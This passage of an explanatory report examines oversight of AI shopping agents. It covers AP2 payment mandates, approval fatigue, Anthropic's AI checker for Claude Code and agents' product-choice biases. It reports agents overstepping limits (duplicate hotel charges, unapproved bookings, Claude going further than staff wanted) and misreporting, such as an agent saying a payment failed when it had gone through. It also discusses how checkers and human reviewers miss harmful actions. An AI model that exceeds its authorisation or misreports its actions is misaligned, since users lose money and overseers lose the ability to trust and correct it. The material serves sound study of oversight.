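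A simpler method is to limit how much money the agent has. According to VentureBeat, a company called Skyfire lets users fund a separate account for an agent, with spending limits set in advance. The agent can't lose more than the account holds, however badly it behaves.

These limits would have helped with some of the Muse incidents. For example, a single-use card would have blocked a second charge for the hotel room. But the journalist had given Muse card details directly. Even with single-use cards, an agent that can request a new one for each attempt could still pay twice.

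A cap also has to leave room for ordinary purchases. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that Meta told investors purchases through Muse averaged more than $200. A cap high enough for the average purchase would also allow a $200 mistake. To block a bad purchase below the cap, the payment system needs information beyond the amount and the payee.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

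Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to supply some of that information. AP2 is an open set of rules that shops, wallet providers and agent makers can build into their software. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user has authorised an agent to buy or pay.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that prompt injection, in which text planted on a web page or elsewhere hijacks an agent, cannot be prevented, and it treats every AI model involved as a potential attacker. The checks must therefore run in ordinary code.

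AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds products, puts together the purchase and carries it out.
- The **trusted surface** is a screen that shows the user the terms and obtains her consent. No language model may run it. It could be a wallet app, a browser or a non-AI part of the agent's own app.
- The **merchant** supplies the checkout, a record of the items and prices, and signs it.
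- The **credential provider**, such as a digital wallet, supplies the payment token.
- The **merchant payment processor** handles the payment for the shop.

One company can fill several of these roles, or even all of them.

Each purchase has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and its final form contains the merchant's signed checkout. The payment mandate covers the payee, the amount and the card or other means of payment. Both contain a hash of the checkout, which is a short code computed from the checkout's contents that would change if anyone altered them. This prevents an agent from using approval for one purchase to pay for another.

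When the user is present, a purchase goes through these steps:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and sends them to the trusted surface.
3. The trusted surface displays the terms. The user confirms, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a token, sometimes with the card network's help.
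5. The merchant checks the checkout mandate against its own checkout and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. It and the merchant then issue signed receipts.

If the user will be absent, she approves conditions instead of a finished purchase. The agent first states its interpretation of her request. She then approves "open" mandates, which contain her conditions and a key identifying the agent that may use them. Once the agent finds something that seems to qualify, it uses its own key to sign "closed" mandates for that purchase. The merchant checks the conditions on the items, and the credential provider checks those on the payment. Software that doesn't recognise a condition must treat it as failed, and a merchant that is unsure can bring the user back to approve the final purchase.

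The open and closed checkout mandates do roughly the same jobs as the "intent mandate" and "cart mandate" described on AP2's previous home page. The intent mandate contained conditions that the user set before leaving, and the cart mandate recorded her approval of a specific cart. PayPal told developers that an intent mandate could cover conditions such as a budget, a product category or timing. The current version defines narrower conditions for items, as the running shoe example will show.

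### Who is turning this into a standard?

On 28 April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body known for its work on replacing passwords, announced that it would develop standards for purchases by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that a working group will review both and develop them further, so AP2's details may change. Mastercard and Visa chair that group, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

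According to Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, AP2 sets out how a user's consent passes between the agent, the shop and the wallet. Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence that a bank, a card network or a shop can check without relying on the agent company's logs. Each party can receive only the part of the evidence it needs, so the bank needn't see everything the shop sees.

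The card networks are also working on consent that covers more than one purchase. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, published a draft framework on 1 September and asked for comments by the end of the month. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent allowed to spend $300 a month on groceries. Several purchases might each be acceptable, but the next could exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo proposes shared "Intent Services" where authorised companies could register and look up what a consumer had agreed to.

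AP2 has a budget condition for the same purpose, but someone has to keep a running total of spending. That is easy if one wallet handles every payment but much harder if the agent uses several cards.

These efforts overlap, and shops may have to support more than one. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that the three companies are trying to make their systems work together. According to Birch, Visa announced live purchases by agents in July, but most of the evidence on AP2 is still about its design. The sample programs in AP2's documentation use imitation payment providers, and the protocol is described there as expected to become critical "in the near future", when people delegate purchases to agents.

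### A mandate for the running shoes

Suppose the agent has found two wide models that suit the shopper, both slightly too expensive. Two shops sell them, and one of these is the seller without ratings. She wants the agent to buy a pair if the price falls while she is at work. In plain words, her open mandates might contain:

| Field | What she authorises |
|---|---|
| Item | One pair of Model A or Model B, each in wide and in her size |
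| Ceiling | $120 in total |
| Merchants | Shop 1 or Shop 2 |
| Card | Her card ending in 4242 |
| Expiry | Friday at 6 p.m. |
| Who may use it | This agent only |

"Wide" appears here only because the agent picked products listed as wide. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines just two conditions for a checkout, a list of permitted merchants and a list of permitted items, and it matches items by product ID. If the agent picked the ID of a standard-width pair by mistake, the software would approve that pair.

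AP2's *Payment Mandate* offers more conditions, including a maximum amount, a total budget, permitted payees and a range of payment dates. None of them concerns the quality of the purchase.

On Thursday the unrated seller cuts the price of Model A to $108 and makes it a final sale. The next table shows what would happen to this purchase and several others if every party followed the rules.

| What the agent tries to buy | Result | Reason |
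|---|---|---|
| Model A for $114 plus $9 shipping | Blocked | The final amount is $123 |
| Model A from a third shop | Blocked | The shop is not on the list |
| A different wide model for $95 | Blocked | The product is not on the list |
| Model B on Saturday | Blocked | The mandate has expired |
| Model A for $108, final sale | Allowed | No condition covers returns |
| Model A, which turns out to be narrow | Allowed | The product ID matches |
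| Model A for $108 when Shop 1 sells it for $90 | Allowed | The price is below the ceiling |
| A second pair of Model A | Uncertain | It depends on who checks for duplicates |

The first row shows a real improvement over a limit that the agent is only instructed to follow. AP2's ceiling applies to the final amount, so the credential provider would reject that purchase even if the agent had overlooked the shipping cost, as in PayBench's charger example.

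The mandate also blocks the different model for $95, which the shopper might have liked. She could have approved a longer list, but she would have had to consider each extra item beforehand. The documentation's examples of purchases in the user's absence have a similar problem. In one, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for at most $1,000. AP2 can enforce the $1,000 limit, but it defines no condition for being close to the stage, so somebody would have to list the acceptable tickets by ID.

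The second pair matters because Muse made much the same mistake with the hotel. AP2 forbids the agent from reusing an open mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. Ordinary code in the agent's software is supposed to enforce this. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors may also reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. The $120 ceiling wouldn't necessarily help, because it applies to each payment and each pair costs $108. A total budget of $120 would block the second pair if someone kept a running total.

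Even a simple spending limit depends on companies interpreting it the same way. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, so $120 is written as 12000. But an example on the same page gives a maximum of 100.50, apparently in dollars. Software that read 12000 as dollars would enforce a limit of $12,000 instead of $120.

### Could the mandate cover returns?

Developers can add conditions to AP2 by giving each one a name, a format and a method for checking it. A condition such as "the buyer has at least 30 days to return the item" looks feasible, because the merchant's signed checkout in AP2's sample purchase already includes a returns policy, although nothing checks it. If a shop didn't support the new condition, its software would have to treat the condition as failed, and the shopper would be no worse off than if she had been asked.

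The merchant, which gains from the sale, would check conditions such as the list of permitted items. It could ignore a condition, but anyone who later compared the mandate with the signed checkout would see the breach. The spending ceiling is better protected because the credential provider checks it before releasing the token.

Using separate mandates for checkout and payment also helps to keep the shopper's spending limit from the merchant. The merchant receives the checkout mandate, which needn't mention the limit, while the payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the payment. An agent can still reveal the limit in conversation, and a merchant that processes its own payments might see it in the payment mandate.

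A condition on fit or value would be much harder to write. The checkout has no field for whether a shoe labelled wide is actually wide, and a rule against paying more than the going rate would need prices from other shops. Some other check would have to cover these, perhaps a reviewing model like the one Shimizu and colleagues tried, but that check would rely on an AI model's judgement rather than a firm rule.

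### What does the signature prove?

A digital signature shows that someone with access to a particular secret key approved an exact text, and that nobody has changed the text since. A signed mandate is therefore strong evidence of its terms, but weaker evidence that the consumer agreed to them, partly because the key may not be the consumer's.

AP2 allows two ways to sign a user's authorisation. In the first, an organisation other than the agent's maker, such as a bank, issues the user a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with it once she consents. In the second, the agent's maker shows her the terms on its own screen and signs with its own key, which it must keep out of the agent's reach. But in the second case, if she later disputes what she agreed to, the main evidence is a statement signed by the company whose agent made the purchase.

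Even a signature made with her own credential doesn't show that she understood the terms. Under AP2, the trusted surface is supposed to obtain "informed user consent", but the verification rules test signatures, hashes and conditions, not whether she was informed. The documentation's sample approval screen, for a $150 pet rabbit, shows the merchant, item name, quantity, price and total, but doesn't mention returns. A company could show much more, but one that followed the sample closely could obtain a valid signature from someone who didn't know the sale was final.

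A valid mandate also doesn't show that the purchase served the consumer's interests. The agent drafts the mandate, so she is again choosing from its shortlist. She can remove a shop she distrusts, but she can't tell from a shop's name that it has no ratings.

In Robb's keyboard sale, a signed copy of his "Allow Always" setting would have confirmed Meta's account of what he had permitted, but he still would not have known, before a stranger arrived at his building, that the permission covered his address.

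### The designers' reply

According to AP2's documentation, the conditions in a mandate ensure that the worst possible outcome is "strictly bounded" even when the agent fails to make the best choice. On this view, the shopper doesn't need to trust the agent's judgement, only to set terms she could accept. This protects well against theft and runaway spending, but she could still lose $108 on a $120 mandate.

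The designers also argue that payment systems need a reliable record of who authorised what. Kaushik points out that banks, shops and regulators will still ask what the user authorised and whether the agent kept to it. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, FIDO's chief executive, compares the task to securing early online shopping. He argues that people needed the browser padlock before they would trust an unfamiliar website with a card number. The comparison is apt, but it also shows how limited the promise is, because the padlock means only that the connection is encrypted, and a dishonest shop can have one too.

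Good records would still have helped in several of the Muse incidents. When Muse reported that the hotel payment had failed, a signed receipt stored in the journalist's wallet could have shown that it had gone through. For the non-refundable Airbnb booking, checking for a valid mandate would be better than asking the agent. A missing mandate would support the employee's account that they had never approved the booking, and a valid one would support Meta's.

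AP2 does not settle how a customer would get these records, because it leaves the storage and retrieval of evidence, and the handling of disputes, outside its scope. It names the shopping agent and the merchant as possible sources of the checkout mandate, so a customer might have to request her evidence from a company she is complaining about.

In the case of the final-sale shoes, the records would help both sides. The seller could show that the customer had authorised Model A, from that shop, for up to $120, and that the purchase met every condition. But the records would also support her claim that she never saw the final-sale terms, because she signed the open mandate before the seller created the checkout containing them. If she had instead been at her screen and approved the finished purchase, her signature would cover those terms even if the screen hadn't displayed them. The law and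 the card networks' rules would determine whether she could get her money back in either case.

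## Does approving each action catch mistakes?

A signed mandate is just as valid if the shopper approves it without reading it. Being asked to approve each purchase protects her only if she notices when something is wrong and refuses. The largest study of how often people refuse an AI agent's bad actions involved programmers' commands, not purchases.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

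Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to show an approval prompt before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains the decision and describes an experiment that compared the checker with people.

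Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was about. Partway through each session, one routine approval prompt showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The checker then judged the same commands.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
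|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the checker blocked 89%. If both had reviewed every command, the checker would have blocked 937 and the testers would have refused six more.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The checker's refusal rate stayed flat. The obvious explanation for the testers' drop is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more prompts. But part of the drop may occur because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, and so make more of the late decisions.

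Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, though. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. If they had stayed that alert throughout, the overall detection rate would have been about 17% instead of 13.6%.

Anthropic was justifying a new default for a product it sells, and it also advertises that customers on auto mode get more work done. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose. Some may have reasonably assumed that a destructive command couldn't do much damage in an environment built for a study. Programmers protecting their own work would probably refuse such commands more often. However, people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care.

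The checker's test was also fairly easy, because the commands were plainly dangerous. Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a harder test using 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than Anthropic's employees wanted. The checker missed 17% of them, about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, does not clearly authorise erasing its history. Anthropic warned that the checker was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high, and the August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

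That weakness matters for shopping because a checker for purchases would have to judge what the individual shopper agreed to, which is where the coding checker most often went wrong. Final-sale shoes, for example, are bad only for a buyer who might want to return them, whereas deleting a company's database is bad for nearly anyone.

On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again for individual and team plans. The experiment and the usage figures published in August cover only Claude Code, so they are weaker evidence about people who use the other apps for tasks other than programming.

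### What people approve in ordinary use

Outside the experiment, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone is weak evidence that they miss mistakes. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands and argues only that such a high rate suggests many people click by reflex.

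Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and users reject 39% of those plans, 13 times the rate for individual commands. This suggests that people engage more with a plan than with the fortieth prompt of the day. It doesn't show that they are 13 times better at spotting bad plans, because a person can reject a sound plan after changing her mind or thinking of an improvement.

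By June 2026, 62% of users had either used a mode that skips approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands typed into the command line. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without making clear how it would affect the files.

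*Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that software practitioners may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep work moving, so repeated approvals don't necessarily show trust.

Anthropic also compared outcomes in real coding sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. In sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and an AI model did the grading. The comparison is better evidence for the direction of the experiment's result than for its size.

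### Why do people miss what is in front of them?

Habit is part of the reason people approve mistakes. When every prompt looks alike and "approve" has always been the right response, people learn to press it before they finish reading. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, adds to this because an approval prompt is also a suggestion from an agent that is usually right.

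People also miss rare things when no machine is advising them. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like the ones airport baggage screeners view. Fleck and Mitroff report in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that these people missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The targets were no harder to see when they were rare.

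Experts also miss more when targets are rare, even when the stakes are high. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 cases with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a breast screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so half of the cases they saw had cancer. They missed 12% of the cancers, while the clinic had missed 30%, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011).

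Researchers disagree about the cause, and what might help depends on it. Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses happen because people get used to answering "nothing there", do so too quickly, and realise a moment later that they saw something. Half of their 20 observers could press a key to correct their previous answer, and those observers' misses in the rarest condition fell from 27% to 10%. For a purchase, the equivalent would be a short delay between approval and payment, with a cancel button. This could help a shopper who thinks "wait, did that say final sale?" just after tapping, but not one who never saw the words.

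A newer explanation for why people miss rare targets is that their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people searching for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some and 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses, although the researchers think rarity probably has some effect of its own. People also took slightly longer to decide correctly that there was no target when their minds wandered. A slow answer to an approval prompt is therefore weak evidence that the shopper was reading it.

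These percentages don't transfer directly to approval prompts, because reading a prompt is a different task from scanning a picture. The approval studies are consistent with the pattern, though. In Yan's study, seven of the 18 actions were overreach, and participants refused 59.6% of the overreach when they decided on every action. Anthropic's testers saw one bad prompt in a whole session. But the two studies differ in many other ways, including how much technical knowledge a person needed to see the problem.

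### Does overseeing an agent wear down the overseer?

The causes so far operate within a session, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the damage also builds up over months of use because "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from an observation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and knows about its current state. She is then least prepared for the rare emergency that her employer kept her there to handle.

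They apply this to AI agents, arguing that reviewing an agent's work takes sustained attention, knowledge of the task and a habit of doubting plausible answers. People keep those abilities by using them. An agent takes over the searching, comparing and deciding that exercised them, and leaves its user with actions to approve. As the agent improves, the user has fewer reasons to step in and gets worse at it. Beginners may never acquire the skill.

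The loop could also change the agent itself. Companies often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk, not something they have observed. A company that sells a purchasing agent could reduce the risk by also counting returns and complaints, which depend on how the product turned out rather than how alert the buyer was at checkout.

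The evidence for a lasting decline in skill comes mostly from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a chatbot or programming with an assistant, and some of it consists of users' own accounts. Shoppers might lose more basic skills, such as knowing roughly what good running shoes cost, which shops are reliable and where sellers put unfavorable terms. Someone who hasn't compared prices for two years could plausibly no longer tell whether $108 is a high or low price for running shoes, but these studies did not test this.

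The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas the user must authorise an agent's actions while it is working, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This reply is stronger for long, complicated jobs than for buying a pair of shoes. A shopper gets useful feedback when the parcel arrives, so she may well learn which of her agent's mistakes to watch for. She will learn much less about faults she never sees, such as overpaying.

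Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving users clearer explanations and fuller records. They partly agree, but explanations can be wrong and can make people more willing to accept a bad suggestion. Better tools also don't cure the fatigue of a long session, so they want employers to provide breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI. Hardly any of this helps a household, because nobody takes over a shopper's approvals when she is tired, and few people will compare products themselves just to stay in practice.

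The last objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems are reliably aligned with what their users want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive people is a doubtful way to achieve it. With Anthropic's checker, a more modest alternative, the agent stays imperfect and a separate program handles routine refusals. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks, but for properties that don't require judgement, such as a spending limit, and not for questions like whether she would want this pair.

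### What carries over to shopping?

A $408 charge for a hotel room is much easier to understand than a line of code, which a programmer may have to work through to see what it will do. Shoppers are also spending their own money, and they make far fewer purchases than a coding agent makes requests. Someone who approves three purchases a week will never face 50 prompts in one sitting. For these reasons, shoppers' detection rate should be well above 13.6%, at least for mistakes that appear in the price.

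Having money at stake helps only to a limited extent, however. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when the rarer targets carried the higher rewards, frequency had a stronger effect than reward. Buying less often also doesn't increase the share of proposals that are bad. If two in 100 are bad, a shopper who sees three a week will go months between bad ones, which is long enough to learn to expect that "approve" is the right answer.

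The bigger problem is that a bad purchase can look exactly like a good one. Anthropic's testers could have spotted the danger by reading the command. But if a prompt gave only the item and price of the running shoes, the shopper could not tell from it that the purchase was bad, however carefully they read it.

Even when people have more information to check, they may be unsure what counts as a mistake. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks. In two of the hotel-booking trials, the participant did not identify an error. The agent sometimes picked a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and it is hard to say whether that is wrong. The most common error, a mismatch between the agent's list of steps and what the screen showed, was easier to define but just as easy to miss. For example,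 the list gave a start date of 4 July while the booking page showed 9 July, so a shopper who read only the list would have approved the wrong dates.

The closest evidence to real shopping comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), in which 22 people used imitation shopping, social media and video sites. Each of the 16 tasks contained one manipulative design, such as a pre-ticked box or an extra item slipped into the cart. Participants did half the tasks themselves. For the other half, they watched a recording of Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in a browser, and could stop it if they disagreed.

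People avoided the manipulation more often with the agent than alone in ten tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. When the site added an extra item, for example, 70% of people avoided it alone and everyone did with the agent. When the agent asked before placing an order, people almost always examined its work instead of clicking reflexively.

That result makes human review look more effective than it is, because Operator was already good at these tasks. In its own earlier trials, it had avoided the manipulation in 11 of the 16 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. In those five, the people watching it avoided the manipulation 25% to 82% of the time, depending on the task, with only about 11 people per task. They also lost nothing by stopping, whereas a real shopper would still need the product.

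Supervising the agent also narrowed participants' attention. Several looked only at the item it had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bag, then went back to the site and decided that it was probably too small. She might have approved the purchase even if an approval prompt had described the bags accurately.

### Fewer prompts, in better places

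Removing routine approval prompts saves time and makes bad purchases a larger share of those the shopper reviews. Suppose an agent proposes 100 purchases and two are bad. If software asks the shopper to approve only ten, including both bad ones, then one in five of the purchases she reviews is bad instead of one in 50, which should make her more likely to notice the bad ones.

The risk is that the software lets a bad purchase through without asking. Let r be the share of bad purchases that it passes on to her, d₁ her detection rate when she sees everything, and d₂ her rate when she sees only the selected ones. If the software approves the rest, selecting prompts catches more bad purchases when:

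r × d₂ > d₁

If a shopper would catch 13.6% of bad purchases when asked about every purchase and 45% when asked only about those the software selects, the software needs to refer only about 31% of the bad purchases to her for selective approval to work at least as well. These rates are illustrative. A careful shopper who catches 90% either way would lose protection unless the software referred every bad purchase to her. Anthropic similarly considers its own checker a clear gain for people who had turned approval prompts off, but arguably a step back for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

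As the formula for the value of review suggested, prompts are most worth keeping for costly or hard-to-reverse purchases, such as a final sale, a non-refundable room or a new subscription. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that prompts also show whether the action can be undone, so that users don't treat every action of one type as equally risky.

For a longer errand, one prompt at the end may come too late. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it has only a 60% chance of getting ten in a row right. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks along the way, weighing the time a check takes against the time needed to find and correct a mistake. They tested it with 48 people on three simulated tasks, one of which was filling a shopping cart. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.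 But the model accounts only for time, and it assumes that users can recognise a mistake and have the agent redo the step. An early check suits a basket of groceries, where one wrong substitution may affect the rest of the meal, but an irreversible payment still needs its own check beforehand.

The high rejection rate for plans suggests that another good time for a check is before the search begins. A plan might read "I'll look for a wide pair for up to $120, including final sales and sellers without ratings." The shopper can strike out the final sales and unrated sellers in a few seconds, before she has seen a tempting pair. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that users record their own view before they see the agent's. A plan can't include facts the agent hasn't discovered yet, so the agent would still need to check with her if, for instance, the only wide pair left was a final sale.

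### What should the prompt show?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of a prompt matters. Eighty volunteers, divided into groups of 20, each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests in email, documents and procurement. Each group saw a different screen. Half of the requests broke a restriction the user had stated. In one case, the user allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the file it asked to send contained the full invoices.

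| What the screen showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Typical time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

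Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Arranging those facts around the consequence may have helped further, but with so few people the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. With the better screens, people took about twice as long as with the short description, found the work more demanding and refused slightly more of the good requests. Half of the requests were bad, which gave people good reason to stay alert, so a shopper who rarely sees a bad purchase would probably do worse with any of these screens.

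The last screen followed four principles, which translate fairly easily to the running shoes:

- **Repeat the user's own words.** "You asked for wide running shoes for at most $120."
- **Show the exact action.** "Pay $108 in total to this seller for Model A, wide."
- **State the consequence in one sentence.** "You will not be able to return them."
- **Let the user check.** A link opens the seller's returns policy, and the screen states that the agent found no ratings.

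The third line matters most here, but Hossain and colleagues tested it least directly. In their study, every bad request broke a restriction that appeared on the better screens. This shopper never mentioned returns, so repeating her request would not reveal the problem. The prompt's designer has to decide in advance to tell buyers when they can't get their money back.

The facts should come from the shop's checkout, not from the agent's description of it, because the two often differed in Zhou and colleagues' trials. Hossain and colleagues likewise took their facts from a record the agent could not alter. They warn that a confident but incorrect summary could produce the automation bias it is meant to prevent.

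A company could test its prompt by repeating Anthropic's experiment with purchases. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. An agent might occasionally propose a final-sale item to a customer who had agreed to such tests, charge her nothing regardless of her answer, and tell her afterwards. This would measure how often customers refuse bad purchases. Planted errors would also make bad proposals more common, which might help customers notice them, though *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found the tendency to miss rare targets hard to reduce.

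Prompts could also show more than one product. A participant who had supervised Operator wanted the agent to list its top three choices and let him decide. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest offering alternatives at important steps instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. If a prompt showed a returnable pair for $114 beside the final-sale pair for $108, the shopper would be less likely to overlook that the cheaper pair can't be returned.

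## Can a shopper tell why the agent chose a product?

An approval prompt that shows the $108 final-sale shoes beside a returnable pair for $114 gives the shopper a real choice, but it doesn't show how the agent picked those two pairs. She can't see which listings it never opened, what order it saw the rest in, or how much weight it gave to price, ratings and labels such as "best seller". An audit trail could list the pages the agent opened, but it wouldn't show how much each factor influenced its choice.

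Researchers can still measure those weights from outside. They offer an agent the same products many times, change one detail at random and count how often the choice changes.

### Measuring what sways an agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* An AI agent saw eight products in two rows of four and had to pick one that would suit a typical person. The products came from Amazon listings in eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines.

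For each category, the researchers generated 500 versions of the page. They shuffled the products' positions, changed prices, ratings and review counts, and attached labels at random: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (an endorsement from the shop) or a notice that few were left. Because of the shuffling, good products were no more likely than bad ones to be in the top row, so if products there sold better, the position itself must have helped them.

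The main tests, in August 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. To separate the influences, Allouah and colleagues fitted a conditional logit, a standard statistical model of choice. It gives each product a score U, which adds up the contributions of its position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product's general appeal. The chance that the agent chooses product j is:

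P(j) = exp(Uⱼ) / [exp(U₁) + exp(U₂) + … + exp(U₈)]

A feature that adds β to a product's score multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(β). For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" label added 1.06 to the score, multiplying the odds by about 2.9. This would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to 24.3%. The table uses the published estimates to show how other changes would affect a product that also starts at 10%.

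| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Price cut of 10% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from bottom to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to top row, with "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

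All three models chose cheaper and better-rated products more often, as they should. But a 10% price cut raised a product's chances less than a move to the top row did, and far less than the shop's endorsement. A shopper approving the result would see the price, but not the product's position or the endorsement.

### Does it matter which product comes first?

All three models favoured the top row. GPT-4.1 also favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it.

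Two remedies did little to reduce position effects. Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain ranked list of product data, similar to the feeds merchants send to ChatGPT, but strong position effects remained. They also told the agents not to be influenced by position. This did not significantly change the position effects for Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, and only partly reduced Gemini's preference for the top row.

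Agents show different biases in other set-ups. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave agents two product pages in separate browser tabs and asked them to put the better product in the cart. They tested 17 models available by September 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the two products had equal ratings, most models that were sensitive to order favoured the one they viewed second. But GPT-4.1 Nano almost always chose the one it viewed first.

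More recent studies find weaker position bias on the whole. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) found that models recommended a hotel 3.7 percentage points less often when it was listed fifth rather than first. Most models were nearly neutral, but Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model, favoured the first hotel by about 26 points. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), agents took the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, and in about 65% of the trials where little else distinguished the products. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), humans and AI agents chose songs from a list, and most of the models showed less position bias than the humans.

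Part of the variation comes from reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models and compared them with field data on human shoppers. The agents inspected more listings than people do, and a low rank had less effect on whether they inspected a listing. Unlike people, they were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Position affected which product they chose mainly at low effort, and higher effort reduced the penalty for middle listings in every model that had one.

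So the same agent could treat the running shoes differently depending on its effort setting, which the shopper may never see. Higher effort usually costs more to run, so a company has a reason to limit it, and the approval prompt would look the same at any setting.

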